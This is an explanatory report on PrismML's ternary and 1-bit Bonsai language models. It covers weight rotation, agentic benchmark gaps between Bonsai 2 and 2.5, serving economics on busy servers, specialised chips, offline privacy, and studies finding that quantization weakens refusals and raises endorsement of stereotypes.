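Part of the improvement may come from rotating the weights before rounding them. According to *Ternary Bonsai 2 27B* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the white paper, the method mixes each block of 1,024 weights using a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1. Each new weight is a sum of all the old weights in the block with a different pattern of signs, divided by the square root of the block size.

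A block of four invented weights shows why this can help. The weights 0.08, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.02 are hard to store with three values because one is so much larger than the rest. The best ternary version is 0.08, 0, 0 and 0, which leaves a squared error of 16%. The first of the mixed numbers is

(0.08 + 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.02)/2 = 0.05,

and the other three are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.05. Rounding these to 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.05 leaves an error of only 1.3%. The mixing itself loses nothing, because a program can mix the inputs in the same way and get the same output. Real gains are smaller than in this example. Weights that already follow a bell curve still follow one after rotation, so the method helps mainly where a few weights are unusually large.

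PrismML also slightly relaxed its rule against higher-precision parts. According to Park, Bonsai 2 keeps 26 million parameters, about 0.1% of the total, in a 16-bit format. Most of them belong to the layers that replace ordinary attention in the newer Qwen models. They add only 52 MB, so PrismML's description of the model as ternary "end to end" is still nearly true.

The 98.2% comes from 20 benchmarks, on which Bonsai 2 averaged 83.9 and Qwen3.8 27B averaged 85.4. Four are mathematics tests on which Qwen averages 97, so there is little room to see a difference. Only two test tool use, and none is a long software task in which the model has to explore a project, edit files, run the code and fix its own mistakes. A Hacker News commenter quoted by Cornelißen objected to this omission on the day of the release, because small errors could build up over many rounds.

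The commenter was right. In November, PrismML published scores for Bonsai 2 on such tasks alongside those of its successor:

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE (harder software tasks) | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
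| τ³-Bench (conversations with tools) | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| BigCodeBench (short programs) | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

Bonsai 2 kept 75% of the original's score on SWE-bench Verified, 55% on AppWorld and 0% on DeepSWE. On the two tests of shorter programs, it kept 93% and 96%.

Both sets of results can be accurate, because errors accumulate over a long task. In a 50-step repair, an extra 0.56% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would turn a quarter of the successes into failures. The zero on DeepSWE probably needs another explanation. A model that fixes 61% of the bugs in one test and completes no tasks in another may be getting stuck in some systematic way, such as repeating itself until it runs out of time.

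PrismML had evidence of the problem in September. Park reports that the white paper included results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, outside the 20-test average, and that they were much less favorable than the average. Yet the announcement named coding agents and long tasks among the uses most sensitive to compression, and claimed that Bonsai 2 "preserves much of the full-precision model's performance in exactly these areas". PrismML's home page, *Concentrating intelligence*, also advertised "stronger agentic coding" and "long-horizon tool use". Bonsai 2 may have improved on the July model in these areas, but "practically lossless" was a misleading description of a model that fixed a quarter fewer bugs than the original.

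### An outside test of Bonsai 2

*Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) compared Bonsai 2 with the 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that most people download, using the same graphics card and software for both. Bonsai 2's file is about 2.5 times smaller. It generated 77.6 tokens per second, 84% more than the 4-bit model's 42.1, and its peak memory use was about 8,100 MiB, compared with 17,700 MiB. Prompt processing was only 4% faster, much as with Bonsai 8B.

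Bartlett then switched off thinking in both models and had them classify 47 messages for a software agent. For each message, the model had to choose a tool, a mode and a scope, each from four options. Bonsai 2 got all three right for 12 messages, and the 4-bit model got all three right for 19.

| Choice | 4-bit Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 28 of 47 | 28 of 47 |
| Mode | 24 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
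| Scope | 28 of 47 | 18 of 47 |
| All three | 19 of 47 | 12 of 47 |

The whole loss was in choosing the scope, which Bartlett says depends on noticing whether a message refers back to something earlier. Bonsai 2 made 29 scope errors, and in 23 of them it wrongly chose "facts". With only 47 messages, the size of the loss is uncertain, but errors this consistent look more like a specific fault than bad luck. A test of tool choice alone would have shown no difference between the models.

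Other users found that Bonsai 2's reasoning ran too long. Cornelißen describes one who ran it on an M1 Pro, asked for a drawing in code, and waited more than 38 minutes at 14.2 tokens per second, or over 32,000 tokens. Another saw the browser demonstration get stuck in a loop immediately.

### What changed in Bonsai 2.5

PrismML says it addressed both faults in Bonsai 2.5. The company says it worked on how the model interprets tool call results, recovers when a step fails and keeps to its goal over a long task, and that it reduced "excessive thinking and repetitive loops". It also reports that Bonsai 2.5 needs fewer turns and tokens than Bonsai 2. The announcement doesn't describe the training behind these changes.

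Bonsai 2.5 has essentially the same original model, weight format and file size as Bonsai 2, but it scores 27.0 on DeepSWE, where Bonsai 2 scored zero. Three-valued weights therefore can't have caused Bonsai 2's zero. Cornelißen attributes the difference to new post-training. This fits what the Microsoft researchers found with ThinkBit, whose scores on long mathematics problems rose sharply after training on better text. For models with between one and a half and two bits per weight, training seems to matter at least as much as the exact number of bits.

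Bonsai 2.5 averages 90% of the original's score on the three software tests at the top of the table, compared with 63% for Bonsai 2. Terminal-Bench is still a weakness, at 85%. The LiveCodeBench score fell slightly, from 83.8 to 83.0. On 16 general benchmarks, Cornelißen reports an average of 82.1, which is 97.4% of the original's 84.3. This is slightly below the 98.2% claimed for Bonsai 2, but the sets of tests differ, so it doesn't show that general ability declined.

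These percentages no longer measure only the loss from compression. If PrismML gave the model extra training in tool use that Qwen3.8 27B never had, some of the gain would offset damage from compression. Bonsai 2.5 scored slightly higher than the original on τ³-Bench, which may be a sign of this. Such an offset doesn't matter to users, but it makes the results weaker evidence about the compression method.

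Users' first results were mixed, according to Cornelißen's summary of the Hacker News discussion. The most useful came from a user's private set of eight long agent tasks. Bonsai 2 and Bonsai 2.5 each solved five, but Bonsai 2.5 took 17% fewer steps and 29% less time. This supports PrismML's claim about efficiency but doesn't confirm the leap in ability, though eight tasks are too few to rule one out. Another user had the model build a Tetris clone on its own on a Mac Mini, at 7 to 8 tokens per second. On a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip, the model hit the output limit when asked for a simple loan calculator and produced nothing usable.

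Bonsai 2.5 is easier to install than its predecessor was at launch. According to the instructions on PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF* page, it runs on ordinary llama.cpp, but this requires the largest of the three files (7.67 GB). At release, the smallest file still needed PrismML's modified copy of llama.cpp.

### No 1-bit version since July

None of the Bonsai 2 or 2.5 models is 1-bit. PrismML (2026) described the three smaller models it released in October as ternary too. By September, the "Bonsai 8B" link in the menu of PrismML's website led to the ternary version rather than the 1-bit one.

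PrismML does not seem to have explained why it stopped making new 1-bit models, but its July scores suggest that weaker tool use was a reason. The company now sells its models mainly as agents, and outside mathematics, the 1-bit 27B model trailed the ternary one most in tool use, by 8 points. The denser packing also weakened the case for one bit by cutting the ternary model's extra size from 3.3 GB to about 2 GB.

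The 1-bit version still has one clear advantage on phones, because it needs less memory. PrismML lists iPhones among the devices that can run Bonsai 2.5 27B, but that model's smallest file is 5.99 GB, and by the company's July figures a 27B model needs about 1.3 GB more for temporary data. The total of about 7.3 GB, before any KV cache, is well over the roughly 6 GB available to an app on a 12 GB iPhone. The 1-bit model from July needs about 5.2 GB, counted the same way.

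## PrismML's wider claims: datacentres, new chips and private use

At launch, PrismML also said that 1-bit models would make datacentres cheaper to run, lead to far more efficient chips and keep users' data private. The privacy claim largely holds. The datacentre claim is weaker, because a busy server reads the weights once for many users and so gains less from shrinking them.

In its press release, PrismML promised datacentres better use of their hardware and lower operating costs and energy consumption. The release also quoted two of its investors in support. Amir Salek, who founded Google's TPU programme, called power "the ultimate bottleneck for scaling AI datacenters" and said PrismML was transforming what datacentres could compute with it. Vinod Khosla said the future would depend on who delivers the most intelligence per unit of energy and cost. Ion Stoica, a PrismML adviser, said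 1-bit models could "scale economically in the cloud", and Bill Jia of Google, which gave PrismML computing time, said efficiency gains in a model compound across infrastructure. None of the four gave a figure, and PrismML's launch material contains no measurement from a server with many users.

### Why the gain shrinks on a busy server

A server usually handles many conversations at once, which is called batching. In each pass through the network, it reads each weight once and uses it to generate one token for every user. Schreiber, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, describes reading the weights as a fixed amount of work that the whole batch shares. But each conversation has its own KV cache, as imec's *What is your GPU* points out, so the server has more cache to read with every user it adds.

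Nvidia's H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second and performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In the time it takes to read one 16-bit weight, it can do about 295 multiplications and as many additions. The chip therefore waits for weights to arrive when it has fewer than about 295 users, and above that number arithmetic limits the speed. *How fast can an LLM go?* gives the same threshold. A weight in Bonsai 8B takes up a fourteenth of the space, so the model's threshold is about 21 users. Above that, smaller weights can't speed up the matrix multiplications, because the chip unpacks them to 16 bits and does the same arithmetic as for 16-bit weights.

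The time for one pass is roughly

max(R, A × n) + K × n,

where n is the number of users, R the time to read the weights, A the arithmetic for one token and K the time to read one user's cache. R is 4.89 milliseconds for the 16-bit model and 0.34 for Bonsai 8B. A is 0.017 milliseconds for both. If each conversation is 2,000 tokens long, its cache takes up 0.295 GB, and K is 0.088 milliseconds.

| Users | Weights and arithmetic, 16-bit | Weights and arithmetic, Bonsai 8B | KV caches, either model | Bonsai's speed advantage |
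|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.89 ms | 0.34 ms | 0.09 ms | 12-fold |
| 16 | 4.89 ms | 0.34 ms | 1.41 ms | 3.6-fold |
| 64 | 4.89 ms | 1.06 ms | 5.63 ms | 1.6-fold |
| 200 | 4.89 ms | 3.31 ms | 17.61 ms | 1.1-fold |

With 200 users, the chip spends most of its time reading caches, which Bonsai's format doesn't shrink. Even with 64 users, a 4-bit model of 4.6 GB gets most of the benefit, and Bonsai 8B would be only about 5% faster.

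The 12-fold gain in the first row also can't be reached in practice, because the formula leaves out fixed overhead. PrismML ran its 27-billion-weight models on an H100 for a single user and got 98 tokens per second from the ternary version and 104.8 from the 1-bit version, though the ternary file is almost twice as large. PrismML attributes the small difference in speed to the time the chip takes to start and coordinate its operations. Reading the 1-bit weights should take only 1.2 of the 9.5 milliseconds per token. A 16-bit version would need 16 milliseconds per token just to read its weights, or about 24 with the same overhead added. The 1-bit model is therefore probably 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast, although its file is 14 times smaller.

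Independent measurements of 4-bit models show the same decline. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, collected public timings for models with 9 to 20 billion weights. For one user, 4-bit weights made generation 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast as 16-bit ones. Their only large-batch result is for Google's Gemma 3 12B on an Nvidia H100. With 256 users, the 16-bit model finished in 14.07 seconds and the 4-bit model in 13.81, a gain of 2%. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) reports a similar fall on an Nvidia A5000, where the speedup dropped from about 2.5 times to slightly more than 1.

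Energy use should follow the same pattern. Once arithmetic and caches take up most of the time, the chip does nearly the same work for the 1-bit and 16-bit models, so the energy per token can't differ by much. Salek's argument about power therefore applies best to lightly loaded servers, which datacentre operators try to avoid.

### What smaller weights still save

Smaller weights leave more memory for users' conversations. An H100 with 80 GB can hold the 16-bit model and about 215 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. With Bonsai 8B it can hold about 267, a quarter more. A 4-bit model would allow about 255, so going from four bits to one adds only about 12.

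The saving matters more when the weights would otherwise fill most of the chip's memory. PrismML measured about 0.66 GB of cache for each 10,000-token conversation with its first 27-billion-weight model. On a 24 GB card, the ordinary 4-bit version leaves room for about 7 such conversations and the ternary version for about 23. PrismML's download page claims "headroom for larger batches", which is fair in this case, and a company could serve the model from a much cheaper card than an H100.

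In tests with Meta's LLaMA 2 70B, the 4-bit system in *LiquidGEMM* (2025) reached 3.16 times the peak output of an 8-bit one. The paper attributes this to the larger batches that fit in memory. The model's 8-bit weights take up about 70 GB, which would leave very little room for caches on an 80 GB chip.

For a model as small as Bonsai 8B, compressing the KV cache would help a busy server more than compressing the weights further. *SAW-INT4* (2026) tested a 4-bit cache on Qwen3-8B, the model behind Bonsai 8B, and found that it raised output substantially at larger batch sizes. A datacentre can also use 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Both methods work on ordinary models.

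### Replacing multiplication with addition

PrismML's case for new chips starts from the arithmetic. All 128 weights in a group are either s or −s, so for inputs x₁ to x₁₂₈ the sum of products is

Σ wᵢxᵢ = s × (±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x₁₂₈).

Suppose a group has only four weights, with signs +, −, + and −, a scale of 0.0185 and inputs of 5, 2, 7 and 4. The signed sum is 5 − 2 + 7 − 4 = 6, and multiplying it once by the scale gives 6 × 0.0185 = 0.111. The usual method needs four multiplications to get the same answer.

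The chip can also skip about half of the additions. If P is the sum of the inputs whose bit is 1 and T is the sum of all the inputs, the result is s(2P − T). In this example P is 12 and T is 18, which again gives 6. Every row of the matrix uses the same inputs, so the chip calculates T once per group and reuses it for thousands of rows. For each row, it then adds only the inputs whose bit is 1, about 64 of the 128.

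In Bonsai 8B this would reduce the multiplications by weights from about 7.6 billion per token to 59 million. It would not reduce those in attention, which multiplies activations by other activations from the KV cache. Attention needs about 295,000 multiplications for each earlier token, or 1.2 billion with 4,000 tokens of context. A chip built for 1-bit weights would still need ordinary multipliers, and would depend on them more as the text got longer.

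Today's graphics chips gain nothing from skipping the multiplications, because their fastest circuits do a multiplication and an addition together. In its launch post, PrismML estimated that chips designed for 1-bit models could improve speed and energy efficiency "potentially by another order of magnitude", but showed no calculation or prototype.

A tenfold energy saving is conceivable for the arithmetic alone. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that a 16-bit multiplication used 1.1 picojoules on the chips of the time and an addition used 0.4. Dropping the multiplication would cut the energy for each step from 1.5 to 0.4 picojoules, a nearly fourfold saving. For 8-bit whole numbers, Horowitz's figures were 0.2 and 0.03, so the saving would be almost eightfold.

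Memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text for a single user. Bonsai 8B already reaches 61% of the maximum that the M4 Pro's memory allows, so a chip with the same memory and infinitely fast arithmetic would be only 1.6 times as fast. A tenfold gain would also require much faster memory, or a way to keep the weights on the chip itself. Simpler arithmetic would help more with long prompts and large batches, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

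### What chip designers have built

Research on such chips is active, though mostly for ternary models like Microsoft's BitNet. Slim-Llama, a processor for binary and ternary weights, is probably the closest to a finished product. A Korean group presented it in 2025 at ISSCC, the main conference for new chips. *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators* (2026) gives its power draw as 4.69 milliwatts. The M4 Pro draws about 35 watts with Bonsai 8B, over 7,000 times as much, but a chip can also draw little power by working slowly. A fair comparison would need the energy each chip uses per token when running the same model.

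*TENET* (2025) describes a ternary accelerator in two forms. On an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, it ran a 3-billion-weight BitNet model 3.3 times as fast as one earlier design and 1.4 times as fast as another. As a custom chip, it was about 1.5 times as fast as two alternatives, which used about 1.6 times as much energy. These comparisons come from simulators whose results, according to the paper, were within 6% of the original data for the competing designs. Those designs were also specialized accelerators, so the figures don't show how much a ternary chip gains over an ordinary graphics card. The paper attributes the custom chip's advantage mainly to less frequent memory access, which fits the limit calculated above.

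*BitROM* (2025) goes furthest in dealing with memory. Its design stores ternary weights permanently in read-only circuits next to the adders, so the chip never has to load them, and it skips every weight that is zero. However, each chip can run only the model built into it, which would make the chips hard to sell while PrismML replaces its models every few months.

Other projects adapt more general hardware. *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions* (2026) ran BitNet's sums of products on a reconfigurable accelerator but did not run a full model, which it left for future work.

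Better software on existing chips may also reduce the gain from new ones. One method replaces arithmetic with a lookup table. Four inputs, each either added or subtracted, have only 16 possible sums, so a processor can calculate all 16 once and then use the four matching sign bits in each row of the matrix to look up the right one. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) describes this method as suited to processors with slow multiplication. It also reports that the best existing ternary routines for ordinary CPUs and Intel graphics chips already run close to the hardware's limit.

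None of these results is a measured tenfold gain over a good graphics chip running a complete language model. PrismML's estimate is plausible for arithmetic-heavy work and unsupported for everything else. The company's move to ternary weights doesn't weaken the case much, since a ternary chip also adds and subtracts, and can skip the zeros.

### Private and offline use

On privacy, PrismML writes in its documentation that "nothing leaves" the user's machine. When Bonsai 8B runs on a phone or laptop, the device does all the computing, so the user's text doesn't have to go to a server. The model needs no internet connection after the download.

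That is true of the model itself, but an app built around it can still upload conversations, and an agent that searches the web sends out part of what the user asked. A doctor or lawyer who chose Bonsai 8B for confidentiality would have to check the app as well as the model. One of the model's main weaknesses is that it is unreliable on facts, and it can't look them up offline.

Any model that runs locally offers the same privacy as Bonsai 8B, including the 4-bit Qwen3 4B, which is more accurate. But Bonsai 8B can run on devices with only about a gigabyte of free memory.

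The same independence means that nobody can supervise the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can screen requests and answers with a separate filter, look for signs of misuse, suspend accounts and withdraw a faulty model. PrismML can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights. The Apache licence is irrevocable, and other people can share copies. Hugging Face's *Bonsai 8B gguf*, for example, is a copy under another user's account, and it would remain if PrismML removed the original. Popular models also spread quickly. PrismML's ternary 27-billion-weight model had 509,093 downloads in one month, according to its download page, although such counts include repeat and automated downloads.

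An app developer can add a filter, but someone who runs the model file on its own has only the behaviour trained into the weights. If compression damages that behaviour, PrismML can release a better version but can't replace the copies already in use.

### How quantization changes refusals and bias

Alibaba trained its Qwen models to decline harmful requests, and compression can weaken that training without an obvious loss of ability. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion weights. It tested each combination for writing quality, refusal, truthfulness and bias, with a language model as the main judge. In ten combinations, quality fell little or not at all while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points.

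The number of bits was a poor guide to how much a model's refusals changed. The worst case was a 4-bit GPTQ version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusals fell by 68 points. But with llama.cpp's most common 4-bit format, the refusal rate, as scored by the judge, changed by no more than 3 points in any of the six models. With llama.cpp's 2-bit format, it changed by up to 16 points.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps explain why results vary so much. Kaya registered the main tests in advance and compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit versions. In one test, the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits. In another, Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8% of requests instead of 45.0%. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

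Kaya then gave the first two models random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. On average these had almost no effect, while reversing the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour. So the particular pattern of errors matters. Nobody can predict from the number of bits whether a compressed model will refuse more or less, so someone has to test each version.

Bias shows a more regular pattern. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three models 12,148 questions that couldn't be answered from the text provided. For example, a question might say that an older and a younger colleague applied for a job, then ask which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Each model answered every question five times at each of five precisions, for 911,100 answers in all.

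When the models went from 16 bits to 3, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Of the questions that never got a stereotyped answer at 16 bits, 6% to 21% got at least one at 3 bits, depending on the model. The share was 2% to 6% at 4 bits and less than 1% at 8 bits, so little of the effect is due to chance.

There is less evidence on truthfulness. The fall in "unknown" answers suggests that compressed models are less likely to express uncertainty, but those questions are about social groups, not general facts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) covers eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, including one whose refusal score fell by 18.8 points at 4 bits. It measured truthfulness by which of several given answers a model ranked highest, so it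 can't show whether compression leads to more false statements when a model generates its own answers.

Users who write in other languages may fare worse. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) found that nearly all the quantization methods they tried made models less safe on a multilingual test, with Korean among the worst affected languages.

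### A test of the 1-bit Bonsai 27B

Only one of these studies, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), includes a Bonsai model. It compared the 1-bit Bonsai 27B, not the 8B, with the original Qwen3.6 27B and ordinary quantized versions of that model. The main test had 160 prompts, each asking the model to continue an article that opens with a stereotype. With thinking switched off, each model wrote five answers per prompt, and two language models from different companies judged them.

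| Behaviour | Qwen3.6 27B, 16-bit | 1-bit Bonsai 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges, corrects or declines the stereotype | 85.6% | 57.2% |
| Endorses the stereotype | 7.7% | 28.1% |

The table shows the main judge's results. The second judge found almost the same fall in rebuttals and a 17-point rise in endorsements, compared with the main judge's 20. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of plainly harmful requests, so a standard refusal test would not have revealed the problem. In most of the lost rebuttals, the original model had declined to continue the article. Such answers fell from 26.1% to 2.9%, while written corrections fell by only about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

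Ordinary versions of Qwen with four or more bits per weight behaved much like the original. This suggests that going to one bit makes the model worse, but retraining could be part of the cause. Ferrara compared the model files and found that all the parameters Bonsai keeps at higher precision had changed, which rounding alone wouldn't do. This is the best public evidence that PrismML retrains its 1-bit models, as the company's earlier wording suggested.

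The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. One person checked 80 of the answers by hand and counted far fewer rebuttals than either judge, but about the same rate of endorsements as the main judge. On a second set of 320 requests in eight languages, Bonsai's rebuttals fell by 12 points but its endorsements rose by only 2, because it mostly complied with the request without asserting the stereotype. Turning on thinking lowered endorsements on that set, but Ferrara didn't try it on the article test.

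Bonsai 8B could be better or worse. It lost more ability than the 27-billion-weight model did, at least in mathematics, but Kaya's results show that refusals don't simply follow ability. None of the six benchmarks in PrismML's launch post tests refusals, truthfulness or bias. The tests Ferrara used are public and Bonsai 8B runs on a laptop, so a developer could compare it with Qwen3-8B before offering it to customers.
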